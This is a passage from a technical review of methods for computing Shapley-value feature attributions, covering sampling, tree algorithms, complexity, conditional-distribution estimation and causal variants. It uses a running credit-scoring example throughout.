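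Olsen and Jullum improved the weights instead. In the original Kernel SHAP, a coalition sampled three times counts three times as much as one sampled once, although computing its value again gives no new information. They replaced this random count with its expected value, given that the coalition is sampled at least once. They also found that version 0.46.0 of the shap library does not add complements for coalitions that contain exactly half the features, and they corrected this. Together, these changes reduced the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy by 5% to 50% compared with the library.

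In Olsen and Jullum's largest test, with 20 features and a linear model, conditional attribution needed between about 2,000 and 300,000 of the roughly one million coalitions, and the number rose with the dependence between features. They set a strict standard, an average error of roughly 1% of what each feature would get if all had equal shares. On a real wine dataset with 11 features, 100 to 200 of the 2,048 coalitions gave shares close to the exact ones.

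Goldwasser and Hooker use a standard technique called a control variate. They approximate the model near the explained input with a linear or quadratic function, whose Shapley values they can calculate from a formula. They also estimate the Shapley values of both the model and the approximation from the same sample of coalitions. If the estimate for the approximation is too high, the estimate for the model probably is too, so they correct it accordingly. If the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the correction reduces the variance of the model's estimate to 1 − ρ² times its original value.

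Goldwasser and Hooker reduced the variance by as much as 90%, which is equivalent to taking ten times as many samples. A reduction that large requires a correlation of about 0.95, so the simple function has to approximate the model closely. Their real datasets had about 20 features on average, and it is unclear how often such a close approximation exists for larger models. Analysts can also combine the technique with better ways of choosing coalitions.

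All of these methods fix their sampling scheme before evaluating v. *ShaplEIG* (2026) treats Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP as cases of a more general procedure that fits a simple model to the sampled values of v and calculates the shares from that model. If the simple model also estimates its own uncertainty, that estimate can guide the choice of the next coalition. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) developed a fast version of this idea, which repeatedly evaluates the pair of complementary coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the shares.

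In tests on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features, Rundel and colleagues' method needed as few as half the evaluations of the best competing method. But choosing the coalitions also takes time. The earlier version of the method took up to 23 hours for a run of 2,048 evaluations. The new version is between 233 and 1,634 times faster, but it still saves time overall only if one evaluation of v takes about a tenth of a second or more. The bank's analyst, who averages 100 model calls of a thousandth of a second for each coalition, is right at this threshold. On a few of the smaller tasks, methods that choose coalitions in advance were still more accurate.

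Researchers can measure these gains only where they know the exact answer, so they test on small tables or on tree models. An analyst explaining a large neural network has no exact answer for comparison but can estimate the sampling error from the differences between repeated runs, or add coalitions until the shares stop changing. A stable result shows only that the sample is large enough for the chosen v. If the analyst estimated v badly, the shares will converge to the wrong values.

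### Why trees are easier

For decision trees, Tree SHAP computes exact baseline and marginal attributions without sampling. It can do this because a tree's output depends on which leaf an input reaches, and the path to a leaf usually tests only a few features.

Suppose one leaf of the bank's tree predicts a risk of 60% for people with more than two missed payments and more than 20,000 euros of debt. The applicant meets both conditions, and the row that supplies the removed features meets neither. A mixture of the applicant and the row reaches this leaf only if both features come from the applicant, so the leaf contributes 30 points to each feature. If the row's debt is also above 20,000 euros, the mixture reaches the leaf exactly when the missed payments come from the applicant, so the leaf contributes all 60 points to missed payments.

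A similar rule covers every leaf. If an input reaches a leaf only when a specific set of a features comes from the applicant and another set of b features comes from the row, the leaf adds its value times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! to the share of each of the a features. It subtracts its value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! from the share of each of the b features. The linearity axiom allows these contributions to be added over all leaves and trees and averaged over the rows. An ensemble of 100 trees, each with six levels of questions, has at most 6,400 leaves. With 100 rows, and one small step per leaf for each row, the calculation needs at most 640,000 steps, however many features the table has.

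This doesn't work for conditional attribution. If we estimate v(S) by averaging the model's output over the rows that match the applicant on the features in S, we have to divide by the number of matching rows. That number varies between coalitions and depends on features that the tree may not use, so the sum no longer splits into separate leaves. The path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP is fast only because it uses an estimate with the bias described earlier.

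### What the complexity theorems say

Computer scientists have studied whether a faster algorithm could avoid the exponential sum. They call a calculation tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as d³. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem in a large, well-known family, which most experts believe is impossible. #P-hard problems, which involve counting, are probably even harder.

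Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared different versions of the Shapley value. They also describe earlier work by Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022), who found fast algorithms for several kinds of model. That work also proved that conditional attribution is NP-hard even for a decision tree whose features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent given the value of one other variable. The first row of the table gives that hardness result, and the other rows come from Marzouk and colleagues.

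| Model | Distribution of the features | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Naive Bayes | – | – | NP-hard |
| Decision tree, regression ensemble or linear model | Independent | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision tree, regression ensemble or linear model | Empirical | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Decision tree, regression ensemble or linear model | Hidden Markov | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
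| Ensemble whose trees vote on a class | Empirical | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Recurrent neural network | Empirical | Hard | Hard | – |
| Recurrent or sigmoid neural network | Independent | – | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A dash means the sources list no result, and "hard" means the problem belongs to a class comparable to NP-hard problems. The empirical distribution is the dataset itself, with every row equally likely. A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another from a sequence of unobserved states. Independent features and the empirical distribution are special cases of this model.

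If a tree ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, one can explain each tree separately and add the results. This shortcut does not work if the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes, because whether one tree's vote changes the output depends on how the other trees vote. A bank can therefore explain a summed risk score much more easily than the majority decision of the same trees.

These worst-case theorems imply that no fast algorithm is likely to give the exact conditional shares for every tree and dataset, but a particular tree and dataset may still be easy. The result for the empirical distribution also assumes that rows must match the applicant exactly, so it does not directly apply to the smoother estimates of v that analysts use in practice.

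Sampling can be accurate even when exact attribution is hard to compute. If a model's output always lies between 0 and 1, adding a feature can change v by at most 1 in either direction. By the square-root law, 10,000 random orders then give a typical error of at most 0.01 for each share, whether the model has ten features or 10,000. This also applies to neural networks, for which exact attribution may be NP-hard.

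However, an error of 0.01 may be too large. If 100 features split a total of 0.5, the average share is only 0.005. Musco and Witter point out that even estimating Shapley values to within a given percentage of their true size is NP-hard. Sampling can therefore find the features with large shares much more reliably than it can rank those with small ones.

### Merging features into groups

One can also reduce the number of players. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the features into groups and applies the Shapley formula to the groups, so that all the features in a group become known together. With 50 features in five groups, the number of coalitions falls from about 10¹⁵ to 32, few enough to evaluate them all.

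Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas argued that sampling would help little by comparison, because the number of sampled coalitions would have to grow exponentially with the number of features to keep the estimates accurate. Musco and Witter's results suggest that this is too pessimistic when v is not too far from a sum of separate effects. But groups also make an explanation easier to read, since few people can make sense of several hundred small numbers.

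Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features that are related in meaning, such as those describing a house's location, or features that depend strongly on one another. Grouping by dependence solves one of the problems with conditional attribution. When the bank's data contained both monthly and annual rent, the extra column reduced income's share from 0.6 to 0.47. Putting the two rent columns in one group returns income's share to 0.6 and gives rent 0.4.

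A group's share is generally not the sum of its members' separate shares. Suppose three features add 60 points when all of them are known and nothing otherwise. If we score them separately, each gets 20 points. If we merge the first two into a group, the group and the third feature each get 30. The pair's total has fallen from 40 to 30, and the third feature's share has risen from 20 to 30, although the model and the data are the same. Jullum and colleagues proved that a group's share equals the sum of its members' shares if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of one another. Real models rarely satisfy both conditions, and there is no standard way to choose the groups, so Jullum and colleagues recommend that analysts consider several groupings for the same prediction.

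Groups can also hide effects that cancel out. If an applicant's debts raise the predicted risk by 10 points and their income lowers it by 10, a group called "finances" may get a share of zero, and the applicant would not learn that their debts counted against them.

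## Estimating the conditional distribution

Sampling and grouping reduce the number of coalitions, but the analyst still has to find v(S) for each remaining coalition. This is easy for baseline and marginal attribution, but conditional attribution first requires estimating how the removed features are distributed given the known ones.

### Why exact matches run out

Suppose the bank's model uses income, rent and debt. If only the applicant's rent is known, the analyst needs the incomes and debts of people who pay that rent. If rent and debt are known, the analyst needs the incomes of people with that rent and debt. Three features require six such distributions (the empty and full coalitions need no estimate), and 14 features require 16,382. The analyst has to estimate all of them from one dataset, and each distribution changes with the applicant, since a different rent means using data from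 different people.

The most direct method averages the model's output over past applicants who match exactly on the known features, but matches quickly become rare as the number of known features grows. Suppose the bank has records of 100,000 applicants and sorts every feature into ten equally common bands. If the features are independent, about 10,000 people share the applicant's band on one feature, 1,000 on two features and one on five. In a table with 40 columns, more than half of all coalitions have at least 20 known features, and the expected number of matches on 20 features is 10⁻¹⁵. If the features are dependent, typical applicants have more matches than this and unusual applicants have fewer.

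The analyst can accept similar applicants instead, but with many known features, the analyst has to count very different applicants as similar to keep enough records. Suppose the values of each feature are spread evenly over its range and the analyst wants to keep 1,000 of the 100,000 records. With two known features, a window covering 10% of each range is enough, but with 20, it has to cover 79%. As *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* points out, a looser standard of similarity breaks the links between features, and if every row counts as similar, the result is marginal attribution.

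Every practical method therefore assumes something about either the shape of the data or how the model's output depends on the known features. In the same work, Lars Olsen, Ingrid Glad and colleagues sort the methods into two families.

### Drawing the removed features

Monte Carlo methods draw many sets of values for the removed features, combine each set with the known values, run the model on the results and average the outputs. In the earlier example, the bank's score equaled income, which had a correlation of 0.8 with rent. Among people whose rent is 1, incomes follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. An average over 250 draws from this distribution is typically within about 0.04 of the correct value, 0.8, so the difficulty is finding the right distribution to draw from.

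The empirical method, which Aas and colleagues developed, takes values for the removed features from similar applicants in the data. It measures how far each row is from the explained input on the known features, allowing for their spread and correlation, and gives closer rows more weight. It keeps only the heaviest rows, enough to make up, say, 95% of the total weight. The method requires few assumptions about the data, but it works only with numerical features and fails when many features are known, for the reason just given.

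The Gaussian method assumes that all features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. The analyst then needs only the average of each feature, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of features varies together. For any coalition S with removed features R, the removed features have a normal distribution with

average μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S) and covariance Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

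where Σ_RS is the part of the matrix that links R to S, and Σ_SS⁻¹ is the inverse of the part for S alone. When only rent is known, these formulas give 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the average income and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for its variance, as above. One matrix thus supplies every conditional distribution. But incomes and debts usually have a long tail of high values, which a normal distribution doesn't reproduce, and the method can't handle categories such as occupation unless the analyst first turns them into numbers.

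A Gaussian copula corrects part of this. It converts each feature to a normal scale according to its rank in the data, draws the removed features on that scale with the formulas above, and converts the draws back. Each feature then keeps its own distribution, even if it is skewed. But the dependence between features is still that of a normal distribution, in which extreme values of two features rarely occur together. If the applicants with the highest debts also tend to have the most missed payments, the copula will produce too few applicants with both.

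Two further methods assume no particular distribution and accept categorical features. Conditional inference trees split the data on the known features, using statistical tests to choose each split. The analyst then draws values for the removed features from the training rows in the same leaf as the explained input. This requires a new tree for every coalition. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to generate data resembling its training set. The version used here, VAEAC, is trained on rows with some features hidden and learns to produce likely values for them, so a single network works for every coalition.

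Training such a network can take hours. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) warn that it can also introduce a bias, because one network has to approximate a separate calculation for every input. They propose a different network, which scores each possible set of removed values. Dividing a set's score by the total for all possible sets gives its probability. There are too many sets to compute this total exactly, so a second network suggests plausible values from which to estimate it.

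For models with outputs between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues prove that the expected error in v(S) is at most √(π/2K), where K is the number of draws, plus a term for the error in the estimated distribution. With 250 draws, the first term is about 0.08. But the proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are everywhere close to the true ones, which is hard to achieve with many features.

### Predicting the output instead

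The second family doesn't estimate the distribution of the removed features at all. The average output among people with a certain rent is also the best prediction of the output from rent alone, if one measures errors by their squares. An ordinary regression can therefore estimate it:

1. Run the model on every row of the training data and record its outputs.
2. Delete the columns of the removed features.
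3. Fit a regression that predicts the recorded outputs from the remaining columns.
4. Enter the explained input's known values. The regression's prediction is the estimate of v(S).

In the income example, regressing the score on rent gives a line with a slope of 0.8, so the predicted score for a rent of 1 is 0.8.

Separate regression repeats steps 2 and 3 for each coalition. It can use any type of regression, but the number of models doubles with each added feature. It also fails if the regression is too rigid. For example, a straight line can't reproduce the output of a model in which debt matters only for people who have missed payments.

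The number of models is less of a problem for linear regressions, because those for all coalitions can be fitted together. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) does this efficiently by using the fact that the combined system of equations is almost entirely zeros. With 21 features, fitting all 2,097,152 regressions took at most 2.5 minutes. With 11 features from US census data, it took between 2.5 and 9 seconds, compared with 19 minutes for the shapr package, which fits the regressions individually.

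Aanes explained only linear models, and for the two real datasets the tests measured agreement with shapr's own linear regressions. The results therefore show that the algebra is right and fast, but not that linear regressions would suit a neural network or a tree ensemble. In the 21-feature test, sampling coalitions in shapr was even faster. It took 6.5 seconds with only 200 coalitions and gave shares of comparable accuracy.

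Surrogate regression trains one model for all coalitions. Each feature has two input columns. The first holds the feature's value, or zero if the feature is removed, and the second marks whether it is removed. If an applicant has an income of 1, a rent of 1 and a debt of 2, and only the rent is known, the input is (0, 1, 0) followed by (1, 0, 1). The markers let the surrogate distinguish a missing value from a real zero.

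A training set that includes every row under every coalition becomes very large. A table of 1,000 rows produces 254,000 training rows with eight features and more than 65 million with 16. With a neural network, one can avoid this by drawing new coalitions at random during training, as Frye and colleagues did. A surrogate still has a harder task than a separate regression, because it has to learn thousands of prediction problems at once.

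### Scoring estimates without the true values

To compare these methods on real data, researchers need a measure of accuracy that doesn't require the true v(S), which nobody knows. Frye and colleagues proposed one, called MSE_v:

MSE_v = [1 / (N_S × N)] Σ_S Σ_x [ f(x) − v̂(S, x) ]²

The sums run over the N_S coalitions other than the empty and full ones and over N test inputs, and v̂(S, x) is the estimate of v(S) for input x. The score is the average squared difference between the model's full output and the estimate from only some of the features, both of which are available for any dataset.

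It may seem odd to compare v̂(S) with f(x), since a prediction from rent alone should differ from a prediction from everything. But the true v(S) is the average of f(x) among inputs with the same known values, so the differences between f(x) and v(S) average out to zero within each such group. As a result, the expected score splits into two parts:

MSE_v = average of [ v(S) − v̂(S) ]² + average of [ f(x) − v(S) ]²

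The expected score is the sum of the estimation error and the variation in the output that the known features cannot predict. This variation is the same for every method, so a method with a lower expected score is closer to the true v.

The income example shows why even a perfect method doesn't score zero. When only income is known, the true v equals the model's output, so the squared difference is 0. When only rent is known, the true v is 0.8 times the rent, and incomes vary around it with a variance of 0.36. The lowest possible expected score is the average over these two coalitions, 0.18. Marginal attribution uses 0 for everyone when only rent is known, so its squared difference there averages 1 and its score is 0.5. The 0.32 above that minimum is its error in estimating the conditional v.

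With real data the minimum is unknown, so an analyst can tell that one method is better than another, but not how close the better one is to the truth. The score also measures errors in v, some of which may cancel out in the Shapley formula. Olsen, Glad and colleagues checked this with simulated data and found that methods with low scores tended to have accurate Shapley values. The score counts all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight. With 14 features, coalitions of six, seven or eight features make up 58% of the score.

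Dependence has a large effect on the score for Abalone, a shellfish dataset. The model predicts an animal's age from seven measurements of size and weight, whose average correlation is 0.89. Ignoring the dependence gives a score of 8.68, while the best method scores about 1.14. Since the lowest possible score is at most about 1.14, at least 7.5 of the 8.68 is error in v, so the typical error is at least 2.7 in the units of the model's output. A likely reason is that the marginal rule creates off-distribution inputs, such as the length of one animal with the weight of another. This counts as error only if the analyst wants conditional attribution.

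### How the methods compare

Olsen, Glad and colleagues began with simulations in which they knew the true conditional Shapley values. They drew eight features from a normal distribution, with neighbouring features correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted models ranging from a linear one to ones with curved effects and interactions, using 1,000 rows, and explained 250 predictions from each model.

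The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate on normally distributed data, as expected. On skewed data with heavy tails, a method that assumed the correct distribution was the most accurate, VAEAC was generally second, and the Gaussian method fell behind. Separate linear regressions were the best choice for a linear model of correlated features but did badly when the model had interactions. Conditional trees and VAEAC did well at low and moderate correlations, and separate regressions improved as the correlation rose. Ignoring dependence worked well at a correlation of zero but was often the worst choice at 0.9. It also did relatively better with only 100 training rows, which are too few to estimate the dependence well.

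On real data, the best method was usually a separate regression of the same type as the model. For a random forest that rates red wines, separate random forests had the lowest score by far. For a model built with the tree-based software CatBoost to predict high incomes from census data, separate CatBoost models did best. This makes sense because the output of a tree ensemble jumps at certain thresholds, and smooth regressions can't reproduce those jumps.

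Based on these results, they advise ignoring dependence when there is almost none, because that is simplest. If the analyst has good reason to assume a particular distribution, methods that use it are the most accurate, and a copula is safer than a plain normal distribution. Otherwise, they suggest a separate regression that resembles the model, or a generative method such as VAEAC. But it is easy to misjudge how weak the dependence is. In the census data, the numerical features have an average correlation of only 0.06, yet the best method's score was more than a third lower than the score for ignoring dependence. Much of the dependence probably involves categorical features, such as marital status and relationship, which that average leaves out.

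### A pre-trained model for tables

A drawback of separate regression is that it requires training thousands of models. Olsen and Christensen tried to avoid this with TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Its developers trained it once, on more than 100 million artificial datasets, so that people could use it on many different datasets. Given a table with known answers and new rows without them, it predicts the missing answers without further training. To estimate v(S), Olsen and Christensen gave it the columns in S, with the outputs of the model they wanted to explain as the answers.

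The five real datasets and their models are the same as in the earlier comparison. Each dataset has 7 to 14 features, few enough to evaluate every coalition, and two of the datasets are versions of Abalone. The table shows MSE_v scores, with computing times for the best earlier method.

| Data (features) | Model explained | Ignoring dependence | Best earlier method | TabPFN, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
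| Abalone (7) | Projection pursuit | 8.68 | 1.169 (projection pursuit, 2 minutes) | 1.135–1.138 |
| Abalone (8) | Projection pursuit | 9.14 | 1.180 (VAEAC, 12 hours) | 1.142–1.148 |
| Diabetes (10) | Principal components | 0.196 | 0.126 (linear, 2 seconds) | 0.125–0.126 |
| Wine (11) | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forest, 9 hours) | 0.129–0.145 |
| Adult (14) | CatBoost | 0.041 | 0.026 (CatBoost, 35 days) | 0.029–0.030 |

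Adult is the census dataset. Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. Principal components regression is linear in the features. The ranges for TabPFN cover three versions, each with one pass or an average over eight passes.

Olsen and Christensen report that on Abalone with eight features, TabPFN scored about 3% better than VAEAC and cut the time from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes. On Adult, where they explained 162 people, TabPFN took three days instead of 35. They warn that the times are not directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and the older methods on ordinary processors (CPUs). The older figures are also CPU times, summed over all cores. Almost all of the 35 days went into training separate models, which can be done in parallel, so 32 cores might have finished in little more than a day.

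On the eight-feature Abalone data, TabPFN's speed advantage also depends on comparing it with VAEAC, the most accurate older method. Separate projection pursuit regressions were nearly as accurate, scoring 1.185, and took under four minutes of CPU time. For Adult, the comparison could have been more favourable to TabPFN, since a single pass took only about 11 hours and scored 0.029 or 0.030.

Olsen and Christensen conclude that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse. This is fair for Adult but not for Wine, where its score was about twice that of the random forests and two of its three versions did hardly better than assuming the features are independent. The version that did best on Wine had also trained on real datasets, possibly including some of those used in this comparison. They consider this a minor concern because that training would have involved predicting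 wine quality, not the outputs of a random forest.

They also tried TabPFN as a surrogate. Marking the removed features as missing worked badly, with scores above 5 on the seven-feature Abalone data. They suspect that TabPFN was trained on few tables with whole columns missing. Supplying examples with missing columns helped a lot, but they limited the table to 50,000 rows. With 14 features, this leaves about three examples for each coalition.

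### Costs paid once and costs per prediction

Total times don't show an important difference between the two families. Olsen, Glad and colleagues timed each step in one simulation, where they explained 250 predictions of a slow model with eight features.

| Method | Paid once | For 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Almost nothing | 37 minutes |
| Conditional trees | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
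| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1 minute 39 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Surrogate neural network | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |

The Gaussian method takes about nine seconds per prediction, so separate projection pursuit takes less total time, including training, from the twelfth prediction on. The surrogate network's total time matches the Gaussian method's after about 3,000 predictions. A bank that explains 1,000 decisions a day would need two and a half hours of computing a day with the Gaussian method, but only a few seconds with either regression method after training.

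Running the model took up most of the Gaussian method's time. Using 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions at each of 250 inputs required almost 16 million predictions, which took about 35 minutes. A linear model made the same number in about three seconds. Monte Carlo methods are therefore much more competitive when the model is fast.

Methods that sample from an estimated feature distribution also have an advantage when the model changes often. The distribution doesn't depend on the model, so the bank can keep its estimate, and even the draws, when it replaces the model. Regression methods learn the outputs of one particular model, so they have to be retrained for each new one. For a model that stays in use for a long time, Olsen, Glad and colleagues suggest training the regressions during its development and releasing both together, so that users get each explanation almost as soon as the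 prediction.

TabPFN's developers have already done its main training, but each prediction still takes computing time. In Olsen and Christensen's simulation, a single pass for each coalition took 64 seconds in total for 250 inputs, including 18 seconds for the predictions themselves. On Adult, explaining another 162 people would add only a couple of minutes to CatBoost's 35 days, whereas TabPFN would have to make new predictions for all 16,382 coalitions.

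### At 100 or 1,000 features

These comparisons use at most 21 features, and those with realistic models at most 14. With 100 features, nobody can fit a regression for every coalition, so the analyst has to sample coalitions. Musco and Witter got good results with ten coalitions per feature, which would mean 1,000 coalitions for 100 features and 10,000 for 1,000. On Adult, CatBoost needed about three minutes of CPU time per coalition. At that rate, 1,000 regressions would take about two days and 10,000 about three weeks, and probably longer because the tables would have more columns. This is slow but possible, and the analyst can use the same coalitions for every applicant.

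Accuracy is a bigger problem than time. The empirical method fails first because there are no similar rows. The Gaussian method has to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances for 100 features and 500,500 for 1,000. If a coalition has more known features than the dataset has rows, the estimate of Σ_SS has no inverse, so the formula for the average needs further assumptions. The earlier example with 1,000 genes used a normal distribution, but it explained a linear model, which needs only the average of the removed features and no draws.

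Single networks such as VAEAC and the surrogates remain feasible because they don't need a new model for each coalition. Olsen, Glad and colleagues recommend them for this case but expect them to become less accurate as the number of features grows. One reason may be how coalitions are chosen during training. Their surrogate network is trained with each feature known with probability one half, so with 100 features, almost all training coalitions would have between 35 and 65 known features. Kernel SHAP draws more than half of its coalitions with at most ten features known or at most ten hidden, and almost none of these would appear in training. Lu and colleagues partly address this by raising the share of hidden features during training, for example from 20% to 80%. A more direct solution would be to train on coalitions drawn the same way as those the analyst will evaluate.

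Grouping features helps more here than it does with sampling alone. Merging 1,000 features into five groups leaves only 30 coalitions to estimate, and fitting a separate regression for each is quick even with hundreds of columns. The analyst can then choose the type of regression that suits the model, but learns only each group's share.

MSE_v still works in high dimensions, because an average over a random sample of coalitions estimates the full score. An analyst can score several methods on held-out rows, with marginal attribution as a baseline. A conditional method that scores no better than the baseline has captured little useful information about the dependence between features.

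## Supplying a causal graph

Even with a perfect estimate of the conditional distribution, conditional attribution gives rent 0.4 of the applicant's one point, because people with high rents tend to have high incomes. Causal attribution gives rent credit only if changing someone's rent would change their score, either directly or through their income. Whether it would depends on why rents and incomes are correlated, so the analyst has to supply knowledge about causes, usually as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which.

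### Setting a variable from outside

A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for every variable. In the version used by Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, each equation calculates a variable from its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it) and from random noise, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. If income affects rent, the equations for the running example could be

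income = U₁

rent = 0.8 × income + 0.6 × U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are independent noise terms, normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Income and rent then have the same averages, spread and correlation as before.

In such a model, the intervention do(rent = 1) replaces the equation for rent with the constant 1 and leaves all other equations unchanged. The equation for income doesn't contain rent, so the average income stays at 0. If we set income to 1 instead, the equation for rent still applies, and the average rent rises to 0.8.

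Causal attribution uses interventions in its value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Given a complete graph without hidden common causes, an analyst can estimate v(S) in three steps:

1. Give the known features the explained input's values.
2. Go through the removed features from causes to effects, drawing each one from its distribution given the values of its parents.
3. Run the model on the result, and average the outputs over many draws.

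Known features therefore influence only the features that lie further along the arrows. Parafita and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts salaries from age, education and seniority. If only a person's education is known, marginal attribution leaves the likely values of age and seniority unchanged. Conditional attribution adjusts both, since both are associated with education. Causal attribution adjusts only seniority, because education affects seniority but not age.

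### One correlation, several graphs

Income and rent could have a correlation of 0.8 for other reasons. Perhaps paying a higher rent lets people live near better-paid jobs, so rent affects income. Or perhaps neither affects the other, and both are higher in expensive cities. With suitable equations, all these explanations give the same joint distribution of income and rent, so no amount of data on the two features could tell us which is right. But they imply different results when someone sets the rent.

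*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives the attributions for a linear model that ignores one of its two features, as the bank's model ignores rent. It includes a case in which each feature affects the other. The table shows the results of its formulas for our applicant.

| Source of the correlation | Average income after do(rent = 1) | Share of income | Share of rent |
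|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects rent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The city affects both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rent affects income | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Again, the only coalition that makes a difference is the one containing just rent. The result equals the marginal one if setting the rent doesn't change income, and the conditional one if it does. Heskes and colleagues proved more generally that causal attribution is the same as marginal attribution for any model if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between the features, and the same as conditional attribution if mutual influence produces all of it.

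Causal attribution can also differ from both marginal and conditional attribution. Suppose income affects rent, and the bank replaces its model with one that weights both features equally, f = x₁ + x₂. The applicant's score is 2. Those two methods give each feature 1 point, but causal attribution gives income 1.4 and rent 0.6, because a higher income also raises the score by raising rent.

Heskes and colleagues split such a share into two parts. The direct effect is the change in output when a feature takes its known value and the removed features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. Income's share of 1.4 is a direct effect of 1 plus an indirect effect of 0.4. Marginal attribution contains only direct effects, so it assigns nothing to a cause that affects the output only through other features.

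### Four methods that use causal knowledge

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige introduced asymmetric Shapley values, one of several ways to include causal knowledge in an attribution. As Heskes and colleagues describe them, these values keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If rent affects income, rent must come first, which gives rent 0.8 and income 0.2, as in Rozenfeld's second story. The causal Shapley values that Heskes and colleagues propose average over both orders, which is why rent gets 0.4 in the table.

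Asymmetric values put more weight on the root cause but violate the symmetry axiom. They also handle hidden common causes poorly. If the city explains the correlation, neither feature has to come first, so the method gives the conditional shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Rent gets credit even though changing it would not affect the score.

Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022. Their value function is essentially the same as in causal Shapley values, but the user supplies a complete graph, which can include hidden common causes and variables that the model doesn't receive. Shapley Flow, by Jiaxuan Wang, Jenna Wiens and Scott Lundberg, gives credit to the graph's arrows instead of its variables.

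| Method | What the user supplies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | A partial causal order | A share for each feature, with more credit for root causes |
| Causal Shapley values | A partial causal order, and the reason for any dependence among unordered features | A share for each feature, divided into direct and indirect effects |
| Shapley Flow | A causal graph | A share for each arrow |
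| do-Shapley values | A complete causal graph | A share for each variable, for either a model's output or the real outcome |

The last row covers two uses. A bank can ask why its model gave an applicant a certain risk, or what makes applicants default. Parafita and colleagues point out that shares of a real outcome don't add up to one person's difference from the average. Suppose the average salary is 45,000 euros, and people with a certain employee's age, education and seniority would earn 55,000 on average. If this employee earns 60,000, which is 15,000 above average, the three shares add up to 10,000 and leave 5,000 unexplained. Parafita and colleagues show that one can assign this remainder to noise if the noise is added to the salary and no hidden factor affects both the salary and its causes.

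### Which effects the data can determine

A causal graph is not always enough to calculate an effect. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it. In the salary example, age affects both education and salary, so comparing the salaries of people with and without a degree mixes the effect of the degree with the effect of age. To correct for this, an analyst can take the average salary of people with a degree at each age, then average these figures over the ages of all employees. A formula like this, which uses only ordinary data, is called an estimand.

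Some effects have no estimand. Suppose each applicant's city, which isn't recorded, affects both income and rent, and rent also affects income. The effect of rent on income could be 0.3, with the city responsible for the other 0.5 of the correlation, and rent would then get a share of 0.15. The same data would also fit an effect of 0.6, which would give rent a share of 0.3. More rows of incomes and rents wouldn't distinguish these cases, but recording each applicant's city might.

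Jung and colleagues estimated do-Shapley values using a separate formula, or estimand, for each coalition of features. Software can find these estimands, but someone must then train models for the terms in each one and combine the results. With 14 features, there could be as many as 16,384 estimands. According to Parafita and colleagues, Jung and colleagues knew of no general method for estimating them.

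### One causal model for every coalition

Parafita and colleagues avoid the formulas by training a single structural causal model with the graph the user supplies. Its equations are flexible functions, such as neural networks, fitted so that the model reproduces the distribution of the data. To find v(S), the analyst replaces the equations of the features in S with constants and draws samples from the altered model.

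The trained equations may differ from the real ones, but this doesn't matter if the effect is identifiable, because every model that matches both the graph and the distribution will then give the same answer. If the effect isn't identifiable, the trained model still produces a number, but another model that fits the data equally well could produce a different one. The analyst therefore has to check identifiability separately.

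In a test on artificial data with known answers, causal models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate shares. A linear causal model fitted badly and had large errors. Neural models did much better, even when one common cause was hidden.

In the largest test, which had 100 variables, Parafita and colleagues explained one case using 1,000 random orders of arrival. This took 21 minutes and 14 seconds, after 16 seconds of training. The method can therefore run at a size where separate formulas would be impractical, but it is slow for routine use. At this speed, a bank that explains 1,000 decisions a day would need about 15 computers running continuously. The test also used a very simple artificial model, in which each variable was the average of its parents plus noise. More realistic causal models would take longer.

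### Coalitions that must have the same value

Part of the speed comes from skipping redundant coalitions. Suppose rent affects income, and the model uses only income. Once income is set, also setting rent doesn't change the model's output, so the coalition of both features has the same value as income alone. Parafita and colleagues' algorithm removes redundant features from each coalition, then checks whether it has already computed the value of the reduced coalition.

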